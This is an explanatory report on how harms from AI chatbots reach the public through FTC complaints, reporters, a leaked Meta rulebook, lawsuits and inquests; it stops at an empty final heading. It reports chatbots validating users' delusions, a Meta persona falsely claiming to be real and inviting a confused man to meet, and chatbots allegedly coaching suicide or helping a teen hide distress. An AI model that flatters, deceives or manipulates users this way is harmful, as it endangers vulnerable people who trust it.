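For *'This Was Trauma by Simulation'*, Gizmodo used the Freedom of Information Act to request a year of complaints about ChatGPT from the FTC. Some of the 93 complaints were about ordinary matters such as cancelling a subscription, but Gizmodo printed eight of the more disturbing ones. In one, a user in Virginia had stayed awake for more than 24 hours because ChatGPT's stories had convinced them that assassins were after them. A mother in Utah had turned to the FTC partly because she couldn't find a phone number for OpenAI.

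The complaints from Utah, Virginia and Washington State, which all describe delusions or a loss of the sense of reality, came in March and April, so the people who made them can't have got the idea from the news stories of May and June.

But the FTC had removed the names, so Gizmodo couldn't verify anything. Some of the writers may still have been deluded when they complained. One accused OpenAI of stealing their "soulprint", and the complaint from Washington describes itself as "testimony from within the system itself". That wording makes it unlikely that the writer copied other people's accounts, but it suggests that ChatGPT may have written part of the complaint. Ninety-three complaints about a product with about 700 million weekly users also show how rarely people think of telling the FTC.

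### Who reaches a reporter

Hill's tips came from users whom ChatGPT had referred to her. When users asked it what to do with their discovery, it often told them to alert the press and gave them a list of reporters. It described Hill as "empathetic" and "grounded", according to The Decoder's *NYT reporter says ChatGPT is steering users who are losing touch with reality*. She wrote about the emails on 29 June in *Why Is ChatGPT Telling People to Email Me?* (2025). Other technology reporters were getting them too, but Hill told The Verge that she was the one who replied.

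So the chatbot that fed the delusions also influenced which users came forward. Reporters were more likely to hear from people who believed they had made a discovery that the world needed to know about. Someone who believes that a chatbot is their secret lover, or who is afraid of being watched, has no reason to email a newspaper. One man told Michigan Public (2026) that he had avoided letting OpenAI know about his "top secret mission" with ChatGPT because he feared the company would shut it down.

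This kind of selection can also change suddenly. If OpenAI trained ChatGPT to stop recommending reporters, Hill would get fewer emails even if just as many people were losing touch with reality, and the drop would look like an improvement in safety.

Published stories bring in further tips, usually about similar cases. A resident of Greenwich, Connecticut, tipped off the Journal's Julie Jargon about Stein-Erik Soelberg, a local man who had killed his mother and himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. Her coverage brought another tip, about Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who died by suicide after falling in love with a persona in Gemini. Both deaths deserved attention, but reporters who find cases this way will keep finding deaths and may miss other kinds of harm.

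Editors then choose the most newsworthy cases. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) examines 71 news articles about 36 cases. Of the 61 articles whose outcome could be graded, 40 concerned a death. The Times collected nearly 50 crises, in which three people died. The two collections differ in several ways, but deaths account for about two-thirds of the graded articles and about 6% of the Times's crises, which suggests that fatal cases get far more coverage than other crises.

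Of the 71 articles Chung and colleagues collected, 51 described a man or boy, and 51 concerned a case in the United States. Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 articles, and police or medical documents in only one. Only four articles explicitly mentioned an alternative explanation. Some of the researchers' search terms contained the word "suicide", which must have raised the share of articles about deaths. The earliest article dates from 16 September 2025, so the figures describe the later coverage, when lawsuits were prominent, better than the investigations of the summer.

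The case of "Jim", a 51-year-old British sign-maker, shows what this process can miss. He spent weeks talking to Grok, stopped sleeping, and went into a psychiatric hospital in April 2025. His family had encouraged him to use his laptop because nothing else kept him still. His doctors took months to connect the episode with the chatbot. Jim found his own explanation when he happened to see a news story about the Human Line Project on a new phone. The Observer published his account a year after the harm, in an investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center as *AI Psychosis* (2026).

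| Person | When the harm occurred | Who held evidence first | Main press account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah complainant's son | By March 2025 | OpenAI, then his mother and the FTC | Gizmodo, August 2025 |
| Alexander Taylor | March to April 2025 | OpenAI | The Times, 13 June 2025 |
| Eugene Torres | Spring 2025 | OpenAI and Torres | The Times, 13 June 2025 |
| Jacob Irwin | By July 2025 | OpenAI and Irwin | The Journal, July 2025 |
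| Allan Brooks | May 2025 | OpenAI and Brooks | The Times, 8 August 2025 |
| "Jim" | Spring 2025 | xAI and Jim | The Observer, April 2026 |

OpenAI and xAI held evidence only in the sense that their systems had received the messages. None of the companies' later changes can be traced to one of these people alone.

Jim's story also makes it harder to infer a trend from the number of cases. The Human Line Project had collected 59 cases by August 2025 and 376 by April 2026. Some of that growth must have come from people like Jim, who recognised an old episode after reading about someone else's.

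### A mechanism without a rate

On the day Hill's first story appeared, Gruber objected that it claimed more than it showed. He accepted that ChatGPT had fed Torres's delusions but saw "zero evidence" that it had caused them. Torres had raised the idea of a simulation himself, and he had been taking several prescription drugs, which suggested to Gruber that he was already unwell. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* (Carlbring and Andersson, 2025) points out that people with psychosis have long worked books, films and new technologies into their delusions.

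The numbers seem to support the sceptics. Fifty cases among 800 million weekly users is one in 16 million, and some people will become psychotic whatever software they use. If, for illustration, one adult in 5,000 had a first psychotic episode each year, that would include 160,000 of ChatGPT's users, many of whom would probably talk to it while they were ill. A few dozen cases can't show that more occurred than coincidence would produce.

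The Times is suing OpenAI for using its articles without permission, as it disclosed in the Brooks story. The lawsuit might influence which stories its editors pursue, and the Times's count of crises covers only ChatGPT. But the lawsuit can't have changed what ChatGPT wrote to Brooks, and OpenAI didn't dispute the excerpts in the statement that the Times printed. The Journal, Futurism and Gizmodo found the same pattern in other material, although the outlets weren't fully independent, since some of the same people appeared in several of them.

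The best reply to the sceptics is that the reporters had found how chatbots can reinforce delusions and weren't measuring how often it happens. Training on users' ratings makes a chatbot inclined to agree. Its answers also depend on the conversation so far, so once it has called an idea brilliant, the next answer tends to build on that. ChatGPT's memory feature, which OpenAI extended in February 2025, can carry these ideas into a new chat. As the history grows, it can outweigh the chatbot's safety training. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its guardrails could "degrade" in long conversations.

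Times reporters gave excerpts from Brooks's conversation to Gemini and Anthropic's Claude and asked each for the next reply. Both encouraged him much as ChatGPT had, at every point tested. Yet Gemini had dismissed the same theory when Brooks presented it in a new conversation. The test was small, with fewer than 20 messages of context each time, but it suggests that the accumulated conversation mattered more than the brand of chatbot.

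Later research supports this account, but only for some models. Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher in New York, tested five models in a conversation with a simulated user who became steadily more delusional. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro validated the delusions. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 became safer as the conversation went on, because the extra context helped them recognise a person in crisis. The danger of long conversations therefore depends partly on how the model is designed.

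A transcript can prove that a chatbot reinforced a belief, but not that the person would have stayed well otherwise. *Characterizing the spiral*, a 2026 review, concludes that no reported case has established a causal relationship. In my reading of the published evidence, Brooks's case comes closest. He kept doubting, ChatGPT kept reassuring him, and the belief collapsed soon after another chatbot contradicted it, as one would expect if ChatGPT was sustaining the delusion. But this is a single case, and two clinicians disagree about him.

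Academic papers don't always add new cases. One of the first studies of chatbot delusions, by researchers at King's College London, examined 17 cases that the media had already reported, according to Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*. Cases from clinicians' own patients are better corroboration. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, had treated 12 such patients in hospital and three more in a clinic by December, according to The Wall Street Journal's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors*. He says the technology is "complicit in cycling" a delusion, but doesn't claim that it starts one.

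A mechanism is enough reason to test a product and warn people about it. But a regulator can't determine from the mechanism alone whether 50 or 500,000 people are in danger, and the right response might be very different for each. In October, OpenAI published an estimate that was closer to 500,000.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI had begun to act before press coverage began. It hired a clinical psychiatrist in March and withdrew the HH update in April because users complained. In June its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, gave staff a presentation on making ChatGPT safe for vulnerable users. According to the Times, the company was alerted by a study of heavy users it conducted with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the trouble over HH, and reports of disturbing conversations it received online and by email. Those reports may have included press stories, but the first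 emails arrived well before any stories appeared.

OpenAI and Anthropic then made several public changes in one week. On Monday 4 August, OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT sometimes "fell short at recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency" and announced reminders to take a break during long sessions. On Wednesday, Anthropic said it had told Claude to point out flaws in users' theories and to avoid reinforcing the beliefs of anyone who seemed manic or psychotic. OpenAI also released GPT-5, which was less flattering to users.

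The Brooks story and the results of the Journal's search came out at about the same time. Both companies knew that more coverage was coming, because the Times had sent OpenAI parts of the transcript before publication and the Journal had put questions to Anthropic. That may explain when they spoke and how much they admitted, but it can't explain GPT-5, since companies don't train new models in response to press questions.

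The clearest case for press influence came later that month, when the Times reported the death of Adam Raine, a California teenager, and OpenAI promised parental controls. The Verge's interviewer thought it "safe to say" that the story had pressured the company. But Raine's parents sued OpenAI at the same time, and nobody outside the company can separate the article's effect from the lawsuit's. By November, OpenAI had also begun searching conversations for discussions of suicide and self-harm.

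Grok had received much less attention for delusions, but it was the most dangerous of the five models Nicholls tested in early 2026. It treated disturbing messages as role-play and never checked whether the user was in crisis. xAI did not reply when The Observer asked about it.

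## The leaked Meta rules on romantic chats with children

Reporters could investigate chatbot delusions because users had the conversations on their own phones and computers. On 14 August 2025 the news agency Reuters published Meta's internal rules on what its chatbots were allowed to write, which no user could have supplied. The rules allowed the chatbots to flirt with children. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, lets anyone aged 13 or over use its chatbots.

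### What Meta allowed

Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" ran to more than 200 pages. Jeff Horwitz, the Reuters reporter who obtained the document, said in *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025) that Meta's staff and contract workers consulted it when they trained the models. He said that if a response counted as acceptable, they did not correct the model, even if the response was far from ideal.

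Meta's standards allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to the Reuters text in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. One approved reply praised the body of an eight-year-old who had taken off their shirt, though the standards did forbid describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed chatbots to give false medical information, or to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

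According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples involving children "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". The passages came with sample replies and reasons, so somebody had thought about them, though it's plausible that nobody senior had read all 200 pages. The people training the models were working from these passages whether or not Meta's leaders had meant to allow such chats.

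Reuters sent Meta questions in early August. Meta confirmed that the document was real and said it had removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role play with children. Several departments had approved those rules, and Meta dropped them less than two weeks after a reporter asked about them. Meta left other passages that Reuters had asked about unchanged and declined to share the revised document, so outsiders couldn't check what had replaced the deleted text.

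### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

The second Reuters story that day, *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), was about an adult. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey, had had a stroke in 2017 and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. He had been exchanging Facebook messages with "Big sis Billie". Meta had created this character itself, though users create most of the characters on its platforms.

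The conversation was about a thousand words long. Wongbandue told the chatbot that he had had a stroke and was confused. The chatbot said it had feelings for him and proposed a meeting. He asked repeatedly whether it was real, and it told him it was and gave him an address in New York. The chat displayed "AI" under the character's name and a warning at the top, but the first few messages pushed the warning off the screen.

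On 25 March 2025 he packed a suitcase. His wife hid his phone and his son called the police, who said they couldn't stop him from leaving. That evening he fell while hurrying to catch a train and injured his head and neck. The next day his family opened his phone and found the messages. He died on 28 March.

The public learned of the chatbot's role 139 days later. The death certificate gave the cause as "blunt force injuries of the neck", so without the family, nobody would have had reason to connect the death with Meta. Meta had the messages before he left home, but there is no sign that anyone there had read them.

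The OECD incident monitor's entry, *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025), calls the death a "direct consequence" of the chatbot's outputs, which overstates the connection. The transcript is strong evidence that the chatbot caused the journey, since Wongbandue had no other reason to make it. But the fall was an accident, and his illness may have contributed to it. Horwitz himself told Hendrix that there was "a lot of bad luck" in the death.

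Deleting the passages would not have saved Wongbandue, because they concerned children. Meta's standards did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people or suggesting a meeting, and Meta kept the rules that allowed romantic role play with adults. Four months after his death, Big sis Billie invited a Reuters reporter to a rooftop bar in Manhattan.

| | Rules on romantic chats with children | Wongbandue's death |
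|---|---|---|
| When the harm occurred | Unknown; Meta removed the rules in August 2025 | 25 to 28 March 2025 |
| Who held evidence first | Meta, which wrote the rules | Meta, then his family on 26 March |
| When the public learned | 14 August 2025 | 14 August 2025 |
| What changed | Meta deleted the passages and later suspended teenagers' access to AI characters | Meta had not changed the relevant rules by publication |

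### Why a scan would have found nothing

The reporting uncovered written rules that permitted Meta's chatbots to have romantic chats with children, but neither story identified a child who had been harmed by such a chat. The usual ways of detecting harm are badly suited to finding a written rule.

If a parent had found a romantic chat on a child's phone and complained, Meta could have called it a malfunction. Horwitz had already reported in The Wall Street Journal in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role play with teenagers, and the leaked document later showed that Meta had allowed some of this behavior. A duty to report incidents, like the one car makers have for crashes, wouldn't have helped unless somebody had first connected a chat with an injury.

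A company's automated scans for rule-breaking are even less useful here, because they compare conversations with the company's own rules. If, say, 2% of a chatbot's conversations with children were romantic, a perfectly accurate scan based on Meta's standards would have found no violations among them, because those standards allowed such conversations.

Meta has had the same problem with fraud. According to the Reuters stories collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people there. Meta's staff found that only 23% broke its rules. The rest "violate the spirit of the policy, but not the letter", according to an internal presentation.

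A database record can also obscure a company policy. The AI Incident Database entry on Wongbandue's death lists the AI as the main cause and classes the outcome as unintentional. Nobody at Meta intended him to die, but the company had chosen to let its chatbots flirt, and a researcher who sorted incidents by those labels would not learn about that choice.

To find the rules, somebody had to get the document through an insider, a subpoena or an official inspection. Checking what a company shows the public isn't enough. Meta's staff learned which terms Japanese regulators were using to search its public advertisement library for scams. They ran the same searches and deleted what they found, aiming to make scams "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Stone replied that the deleted advertisements were also removed from Meta's platforms. Even if that is true, a regulator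 who judged the whole platform by those searches would have underestimated the number of scams on it.

### Subpoenas and orders

In response to the leak, Senator Markey's office published a letter to Meta that cited the Reuters story and an earlier letter about chatbots. Markey had sent Meta that earlier letter in September 2023, almost two years before the public saw the rules. The Texas attorney general also opened an investigation into Meta and other companies.

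New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, was already suing Meta over the safety of children on Facebook and Instagram. Aaj TV's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* reports that the state obtained employees' emails and messages through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must give the other its evidence. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reports that a filing made public on 26 January 2026 included documents indicating that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had approved minors' access to AI companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions.

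The filing gave a more mixed picture than the headlines did. Zuckerberg had opposed "explicit" conversations with minors but rejected parental controls, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*. Stone called the state's account inaccurate and said it relied on selective information, according to IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online*. Still, the documents fit the account two insiders had given Reuters in August, that Zuckerberg had scolded managers in 2024 for being too cautious about digital companions. The documents obtained by subpoena showed who had made the decisions, which the leaked standards could not, but the public had to wait another five months for them.

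At the trial, which began in February, Meta's lawyer argued that the company had repeatedly warned everyone that harmful content gets past its safeguards, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* (2026). That argument is reasonable for content that strangers post, but not for romantic chats with children, because the leaked rules allowed them. Meta's lawyers had tried to keep testimony about chatbots out of the trial. The jury awarded $375 million because Meta had hidden the harm its apps did to mental health, and in August 2026 a judge added $567 million and decided that Meta must do more to protect its youngest users, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. The case was mostly about social media, so neither sum measures the harm done by chatbots.

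The FTC (2025) made the most thorough official demand in September 2025, when it ordered Meta, its subsidiary Instagram, Alphabet (which owns Google), Character.AI's maker, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave them 45 days to send sworn answers. It required all their rules on what the chatbots may produce, "without regard to time period", which should include the passages Meta had just deleted. It also asked how each company had decided whether to allow sexual conversations with minors, and how common these conversations were in each age group. No leak or lawsuit had revealed how common they were, and without that information nobody can say how many children the rules affected.

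The leak was only part of the reason for the order. *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2025) cites both Horwitz's April story in the Journal and reports that employees had warned their companies. Its footnotes also cite speeches from April and June in which she encouraged such a study, well before the August leak. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (Meador, 2025) begins with the death of Adam Raine. The commissioners learned of these cases from press reports and lawsuits, so the inspection depended on channels it might one day replace.

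The FTC's study has also been slow. In an interview with MLex (2026) published in June, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that data was arriving and he expected to publish a report "sometime next year". That would be quick for the FTC, which usually takes about five years to complete such a study, but the public will have waited more than fifteen months. The FTC is also allowed to publish companies' confidential information only in aggregate or anonymous form. If the FTC had found the Meta standards before Reuters did, it might have made Meta change them, but parents would probably not have been able to read them.

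Meanwhile, in October 2025, Meta previewed controls that would let parents switch off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters. On 23 January 2026, before releasing those controls, it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters worldwide (Reuters, *Meta halts teens’ access to AI characters globally*, 2026). Diallo's *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (2026) reported that the suspension would last until Meta had built a version for teenagers, which would stick to topics such as education, sport and hobbies. Meta made the announcement three days before the New Mexico documents became public and about two weeks before the trial. The deletions in August clearly followed from Reuters' questions, but the suspension could equally have been a response to the trial, the FTC or the general outcry.

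### What a leak needs

A leak requires somebody who has seen the document, objects to it, and will risk their job to pass it on. Large companies have more such people. Hundreds of employees and contractors might consult a large company's training standards, so a leak is harder to trace to one person than at a start-up with 15 staff, where the chief executive could probably guess who was responsible.

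Reporters also have to protect their sources. Reuters wrote only that it had "seen" the document and did not name the current and former employees it interviewed. Readers therefore can't judge why somebody leaked the rules or what that person held back. Insiders willing to be identified can testify in court instead. A Meta whistleblower did so in a federal trial over social media in August 2026, according to Law360's *Zuckerberg Can't Be Trusted On Kids' Safety Online, Jury Told*.

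Then the newsroom has to establish that the material is genuine. Horwitz was well placed to do this because he had covered Meta for six years, had broken the story of an earlier large leak from the company in 2021, and had pursued the chatbot story at two employers. Meta also confirmed that the material was genuine, which it didn't have to do. If it had refused to comment, Reuters would have had to rely on its interviews and its tests of the chatbots, and the story would have been easier to dismiss.

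Leaks come disproportionately from companies that reporters already follow. A Meta employee with a troubling document knows whom to call, since Horwitz still covers the company. He told Hendrix that his move to Reuters had been a chance to cover something else, and that he had "so far completely failed to take it". OpenAI staff also talk to the press, as they did after a mass shooting in Canada. An employee of a small companion app, or of a company whose staff work in a language that few technology reporters read, may have nobody to tell. The FTC's study won't fill much of this gap. Ferguson said the agency had chosen its companies "very selectively" so that the study wouldn't last forever.

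Parts of Meta's standards were appalling, but because they were written down, people could object to particular sentences once the document became public. A competitor that left the same decisions to each contractor's judgment would have had no rules to leak, and might have produced worse chats without a scandal. After the Reuters story, Willison (2025) wrote that documents like Meta's are some of the best documentation of how these systems can be expected to behave, and wished that AI companies were more open about such decisions. Publishing the rules would let outsiders criticise them without waiting for a leak, though outsiders would still need a way to check that the company trained its models on those rules.

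## Deaths that surfaced through families, courts and inquests

Meta's rules became public because an insider passed on a document. When a chatbot user dies, the evidence is usually on a phone or laptop, where a parent, friend or police officer finds it and may not have been looking for a chatbot. The public learns of the evidence only if someone then sues, writes about it or holds an inquest.

In March 2023, the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported an early case, in which a man died by suicide after weeks of conversation with a chatbot on the app Chai. His widow, who stayed anonymous, had found the messages. The subject got far more attention in the United States after a mother in Florida went to court under her own name.

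### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Orlando, died by suicide on 28 February 2024. He had spent months talking to a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character and had become deeply attached to it. His parents noticed he was withdrawing and took him to a therapist, but they didn't know about the chatbot's part in his life. His mother, Megan Garcia, has said she learned of the conversations from the police, who found Character.AI open on his phone.

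Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google on 22 October 2024, and The New York Times published her story the next day. The detection delay, counted from the death, was 237 days, or nearly eight months, and Character.AI had the messages the whole time. Lawyers probably needed some of that time to prepare the case. The two firms that represented her write in a petition included in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) that they had been investigating such harms since July 2024.

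When Garcia sued, Character.AI announced that it would show a suicide-prevention line to users who typed certain phrases. In court it argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 the judge was not ready to accept that argument and let most of the case go ahead. She also treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, which brought those claims under a body of law that *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of university slides, describes as well developed and sometimes "highly punitive". In November 2025, with other families suing and regulators asking questions, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended chats. Two months later, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

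### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His father searched his phone for an explanation, expecting to find it in text messages or on social media, and found it in ChatGPT. Adam had first used the chatbot for schoolwork.

His parents sued OpenAI and Altman on 26 August, and the Times published its story the same day, 137 days after the death. The parents allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content while he was alive, and that nobody stepped in. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they also allege that OpenAI could stop dangerous conversations and used the same technology to block requests for copyrighted material. If they are right, OpenAI had labelled evidence, and not only stored conversations, months before the public heard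 about the case.

On the day the lawsuit was filed, OpenAI published a blog post about users in crisis, and it introduced parental controls about a month later. It denies that ChatGPT caused the death. The case is pending in San Francisco, where a judge is handling it together with dozens of others.

### An essay and two inquests

Sophie Rottenberg's conversations with ChatGPT became public without a lawsuit. She died in February 2025, and her family didn't discover the conversations until July, when her best friend thought to check ChatGPT. Her mother, Laura Reiley, published an essay about them in the Times on 18 August, weeks after the family found the messages and a little over six months after the death. For about five of those months, nobody outside OpenAI could have known there was anything to find. Adam Raine's father found the evidence much sooner after his son's death, but the lawsuit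 then took months.

Courts also seldom hear complaints like Reiley's. By her account, ChatGPT gave her daughter, Sophie, a good deal of sensible advice, including to seek professional help. She objected that it also made it easier for Sophie to hide the worst from the people around her, and that it alerted nobody. A lawyer would struggle to build a wrongful-death claim against a chatbot that kept recommending a therapist, but the harm Reiley described may be much more common than the harms in the lawsuits. Few bereaved parents, though, are journalists who can get an essay into a national newspaper. Chatterjee's report shows that the press was still referring to it a year later, but no change at OpenAI can be traced to the essay alone.

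Coroners in England must investigate deaths that appear violent or unnatural, or whose cause is unknown, and they hear evidence in public whether or not a family is willing to sue or write about the death. Luca Cella Walker, a 16-year-old from Hampshire, died on 4 May 2025. On 31 March 2026 an inquest in Winchester heard that he had asked ChatGPT for advice on suicide hours before his death, according to The Guardian's *Teenager died after asking ChatGPT* (2026). The hearing came 331 days after he died, a longer delay than in Setzer's case or Raine's.

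An inquest in Bolton examined the death of Charlotte Leader, 23, which no relative had reported. A housing provider could not get into her flat, and a welfare check found that she had been dead for about a year. According to Particle.news' *Coroner Leaves Cause Unresolved in Bolton Woman's Death*, the last activity on her phone was a series of messages sent to ChatGPT on 30 July 2024, asking for help, and police noted that she had no other contacts. The pathologist couldn't determine why she died, and the coroner recorded an open conclusion.

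Leader's death doesn't count as an incident, because nobody can say whether ChatGPT harmed her. It does show that inquests can reveal chatbot use in cases that families and courts would miss, since there was apparently no relative to unlock her phone and no lawyer would have taken the case. However, a coroner learns of a chatbot only if somebody examines the device and thinks the conversation worth mentioning.

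### From one lawsuit to 33

On 6 November 2025, lawyers filed seven suits against OpenAI in California. Four were over the deaths of Zane Shamblin (23), Amaurie Lacey (17), Joshua Enneking and Joe Ceccanti (48). In the other three, Hannah Madden, Jacob Irwin and Allan Brooks sued over harm to themselves. The lawyers' petition ties all seven cases, and Raine's, to GPT-4o and to harm in or after April 2025, the month OpenAI released and withdrew the update that made the model more flattering.

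Dupré reports in *ChatGPT’s Dark Side Encouraged Wave of Suicides, Grieving Families Say* that Shamblin's parents claim ChatGPT glorified suicide in its last, four-hour conversation with him and recommended a crisis line only once. OpenAI called the cases "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support.

But reporters already knew about three of the cases in the suits. The Wall Street Journal had reported Irwin's in July, and The Times had reported Brooks's in August. Ceccanti's wife, Kate Fox, had been giving interviews to Futurism since before he died, as Dupré notes, so a reporter knew he was in trouble while he was still alive.

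Google faced a similar claim in early 2026. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in October 2025. His father alleges that Gemini drew him into a delusional world and then coached him through suicide, according to the Pulitzer Center's text of the Observer investigation. Google replied that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis line many times. The public learned of the case four or five months after his death, and Google had the conversations the whole time.

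The newest kind of claim concerns a girl who survived. A family in North Carolina sued Google on 2 November 2026 over their 13-year-old daughter's use of Gemini on a school-issued laptop. The New Indian Express' *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026) calls it the first known case to accuse Google of negligence over AI on these laptops. The parents allege she began using Gemini heavily in December 2025, and that it convinced her she had major psychological disorders and coached her to hide her distress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026), the school's monitoring software flagged a document she had written on 17 March 2026, which let staff and her parents step in. The family alleges Google's own products never raised an alert.

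This near miss has an unusually clear record of who noticed what. Google hosted both the chats and the document, yet the alarm came from another company's software, which the school was running independently. The public didn't hear of it for seven and a half months. The case has since moved to federal court, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

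| Person | When the harm occurred | Who held evidence first | When the public learned | Delay | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer | Died 28 February 2024 | Character.AI, then police and his mother | October 2024, lawsuit and press | 237 days | Crisis pop-up; later no open-ended chats for minors |
| Sophie Rottenberg | Died February 2025 | OpenAI, then her family in July | August 2025, essay | About 6 months | Nothing traced to this case alone |
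| Adam Raine | Died 11 April 2025 | OpenAI, then his father | August 2025, lawsuit and press | 137 days | Parental controls |
| Luca Cella Walker | Died 4 May 2025 | OpenAI | March 2026, inquest | 331 days | Nothing traced to this case alone |
| Jonathan Gavalas | Died October 2025 | Google | Early 2026, lawsuit and press | 4 to 5 months | Nothing traced to this case alone |
| North Carolina girl | December 2025 to March 2026 | Google, then her school | November 2026, lawsuit | About 7½ months | Lawsuit pending |

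The table counts each delay from the death or the rescue. The conversations had been going on for weeks or months by then, so the period in which someone might have stopped the harm was longer than the delays listed.

The number of suits has risen quickly. In February 2026, San Francisco judge Stephen Murphy ordered that twelve cases against OpenAI be handled together, though the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) gives the number as 13. The group had grown to 33 by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

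This latest count covers only one group of suits against OpenAI. It leaves out the claims against Google and Character.AI, and the suits against OpenAI in federal courts and other states.

One incident can also lead to several lawsuits, so the number of suits is not the number of incidents. After Stein-Erik Soelberg's murder-suicide in August 2025, the estate of his mother, Suzanne Adams, sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, Fortune (2025) reported. His own estate sued separately in federal court. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss that case because of the Adams suit, but he refused, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Michigan Public reported in April on seven more suits, all concerning a single mass shooting in Canada.

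### What a court can compel

Reporters can't stop a company from deleting its records, but anyone who expects a lawsuit must preserve the evidence. In the newspapers' copyright case, a judge went further in 2025 and ordered OpenAI to keep even conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI fought a later order to hand over a sample, arguing in a court memorandum that its process for removing identities would still leave private details in the conversations (OpenAI, 2025). That is a fair worry, because people tell chatbots things that are painful to see exposed even without their names.

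The company's copy of a conversation can also correct the family's copy. Character.AI has said that Setzer rewrote some of the most sexual replies, using a feature that lets users edit what a character has written. A reporter who has only the phone may be unable to check that claim, but a court can compare the chats on the phone with those on the company's servers.

The plaintiffs will also seek documents that no family could have. These include internal safety evaluations, messages about product plans, and records of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). For the first eight cases alone, the lawyers estimate in their petition that at least 20 corporate staff, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses will be deposed. Witnesses in a deposition usually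 have to answer questions that a company spokesman could ignore if a reporter asked them, and lying under oath is a crime.

Very little of this has reached the public yet. Lawyers write a complaint before they have the company's documents, so most of what people know about these deaths still comes from the families' own devices. Coordination added to the delay, because the February order paused the cases and barred motions about evidence until a new judge took over. In August, almost a year after the Raines sued, the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

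OpenAI supported coordination, and the Raines opposed it. It makes sense to question each OpenAI employee once instead of 33 times, but the oldest case now has to move at the pace of the group. Litigation is much too slow to detect a harm early, though it may be the best available way to find out what a company knew.

### Settlements and sealed files

Documents that a company hands over in a lawsuit don't automatically become public. A protective order usually keeps them confidential until someone files them in court or uses them at trial, and even then a judge can seal them. If the case settles first, most of them stay private.

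Garcia's case over Setzer's death was due to go to trial in November 2026, and staff of Character.AI and Google might have had to testify about what they had known. The January 2026 settlement cancelled the trial. The companies did not disclose the terms, and no jury will decide whether the chatbot contributed to his death. A writer for Politico had called the May 2025 ruling AI's "Big Tobacco Moment", according to *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability*. But the tobacco cases changed public opinion largely because the industry's internal papers came out, and a settlement before trial prevents that kind of disclosure.

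It would be unfair to blame the families for settling. The public has a real interest in the documents, but bereaved parents have no duty to serve it. A trial would have put a dead boy's most private messages in front of a jury, and his mother might have lost. A settlement ends the ordeal and provides compensation.

Garcia's complaint and the judge's ruling also remain public despite the settlement, and her lawyers still have the experience they gained. They state in their petition that the Raine suit "built in large part on the Character.AI case findings and claims". One family's case can therefore help bring another to light, even if its own files stay private.

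Sealing affects ongoing cases too. OpenAI gave the court Adam Raine's transcripts under seal, which protects his privacy but lets the public read only the passages each side has chosen to quote.

### Did the chatbot cause the death?

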